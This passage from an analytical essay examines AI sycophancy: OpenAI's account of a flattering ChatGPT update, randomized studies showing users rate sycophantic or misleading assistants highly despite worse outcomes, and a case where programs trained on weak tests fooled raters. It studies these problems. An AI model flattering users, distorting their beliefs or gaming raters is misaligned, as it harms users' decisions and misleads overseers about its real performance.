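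The later account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the evidence the company had before release. The company's offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, a randomized comparison in which a small number of users got the new version. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and usage patterns. The results suggested users liked the update.

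Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and no evaluation required for release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive test results and released the update. The rollout finished on 25 April, and by 27 April the company had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

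The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company calls this an early assessment and gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the new signal contributed.

Thumbs ratings were thus part of both the reward and the test. Randomization can't make approval a measure of benefit, and a larger A/B test would only have measured the effect on approval more precisely. Similarly, if the arrhythmia trial had used suppression of extra beats as its primary endpoint, its randomized comparison would have favoured the drugs.

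Both accounts document a conflict between users' immediate approval and the company's own standards for its model's behavior, which explicitly discourage sycophancy, but neither measures harm to users.

### Randomized experiments with two endpoints

Other researchers have run randomized experiments that measured both immediate approval and something closer to benefit. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant, one on ratings given right after each conversation and the other on ratings given after a simulation had shown how the purchase turned out. A language model supplied the training ratings.

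They then randomly assigned 200 people to one of the two assistants. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn a product's features only from the assistant. Utility was −1 for a product that did not meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
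|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (buyers who returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that measured only the outcome in the first row would have found the assistants about equal, with a difference of 0.05 and a margin of error of about 0.28. The difference in utility was 0.59 in the opposite direction, with a margin of error of about 0.21.

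The link between label and benefit also depended on the policy. Immediate satisfaction was significantly correlated with utility for people who used the assistant trained on simulated outcomes, but not for people who used the other assistant. A developer who had found that raters' judgments tracked utility for the first assistant could not have assumed the same for the second. The experiment used invented products and a small language model, so it shows that satisfaction and utility can diverge, but not how often they do.

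In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison for personal advice. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that was either sycophantic or not. People rated the sycophantic assistant's responses 9 percent higher in quality and trusted it more. They also became more confident that they had been right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants in total and again find that people were less willing to repair the relationship.

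Willingness to repair a relationship is closer to benefit than a quality rating, but it is still a surrogate. The experiment recorded what people intended to do, not whether they apologized, and some of them may have been in the right.

Records of ordinary use support the same conclusion, though less conclusively because nobody assigned the conversations at random. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses also sometimes preferred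 the riskier response.

The same study suggests that waiting for the outcome before asking for a rating would not always help. Some users who sent personal messages drafted by the assistant said later in the conversation that they regretted it. But most users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs, so they would probably have given a favourable rating later too.

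### When preference is the true endpoint

For some requests, the label may already measure what matters. Someone who asks for a funnier birthday poem wants to enjoy it, so a rating of how much they enjoy it measures the benefit directly. Similarly, a painkiller that relieves pain doesn't also have to lengthen life. Requiring a further outcome in such cases would replace the user's taste with a researcher's idea of what is good for them.

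This argument applies to the preferences of the person who receives the response. A paid rater's preference is still a surrogate for the user's, and users differ. OpenAI acknowledged that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The timing of the rating also matters, because a compliment that pleases someone once may irritate them by the tenth conversation.

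Style is also hard to separate from substance in training. A rater may reasonably prefer a confident tone in a toast or a short story. If the same reward model scores medical answers, the policy can learn to sound confident about drug doses too, and that tone affects whether readers check the facts. As with the Upworthy headlines, a measure that is valid for one outcome can be almost useless for another.

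### When a checked answer can replace the label

In mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid raters' mistakes by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. The experiment in which Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness supports this approach. But the check has to cover enough cases. Training a model to pass only the two easiest tests produced programs that fooled raters without being correct more often.

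A correct answer may also be less useful if the user can't tell why it is right, since they may have no good reason to rely on it. In the reading task, rewarding only the choice of answer made the model right more often but did not improve its explanations. Raters generally found these unconvincing and often chose "unsure".

The answer key for the reading task was itself a human judgment, made by three to five people with no time limit. Giving raters more time and the full text makes the label a better surrogate, even where no program can check the answer. However, many requests for personal advice have no agreed answer. Good results on checkable tasks are little evidence that a model gives good advice, because it can flatter its users without scoring any lower in mathematics or coding.
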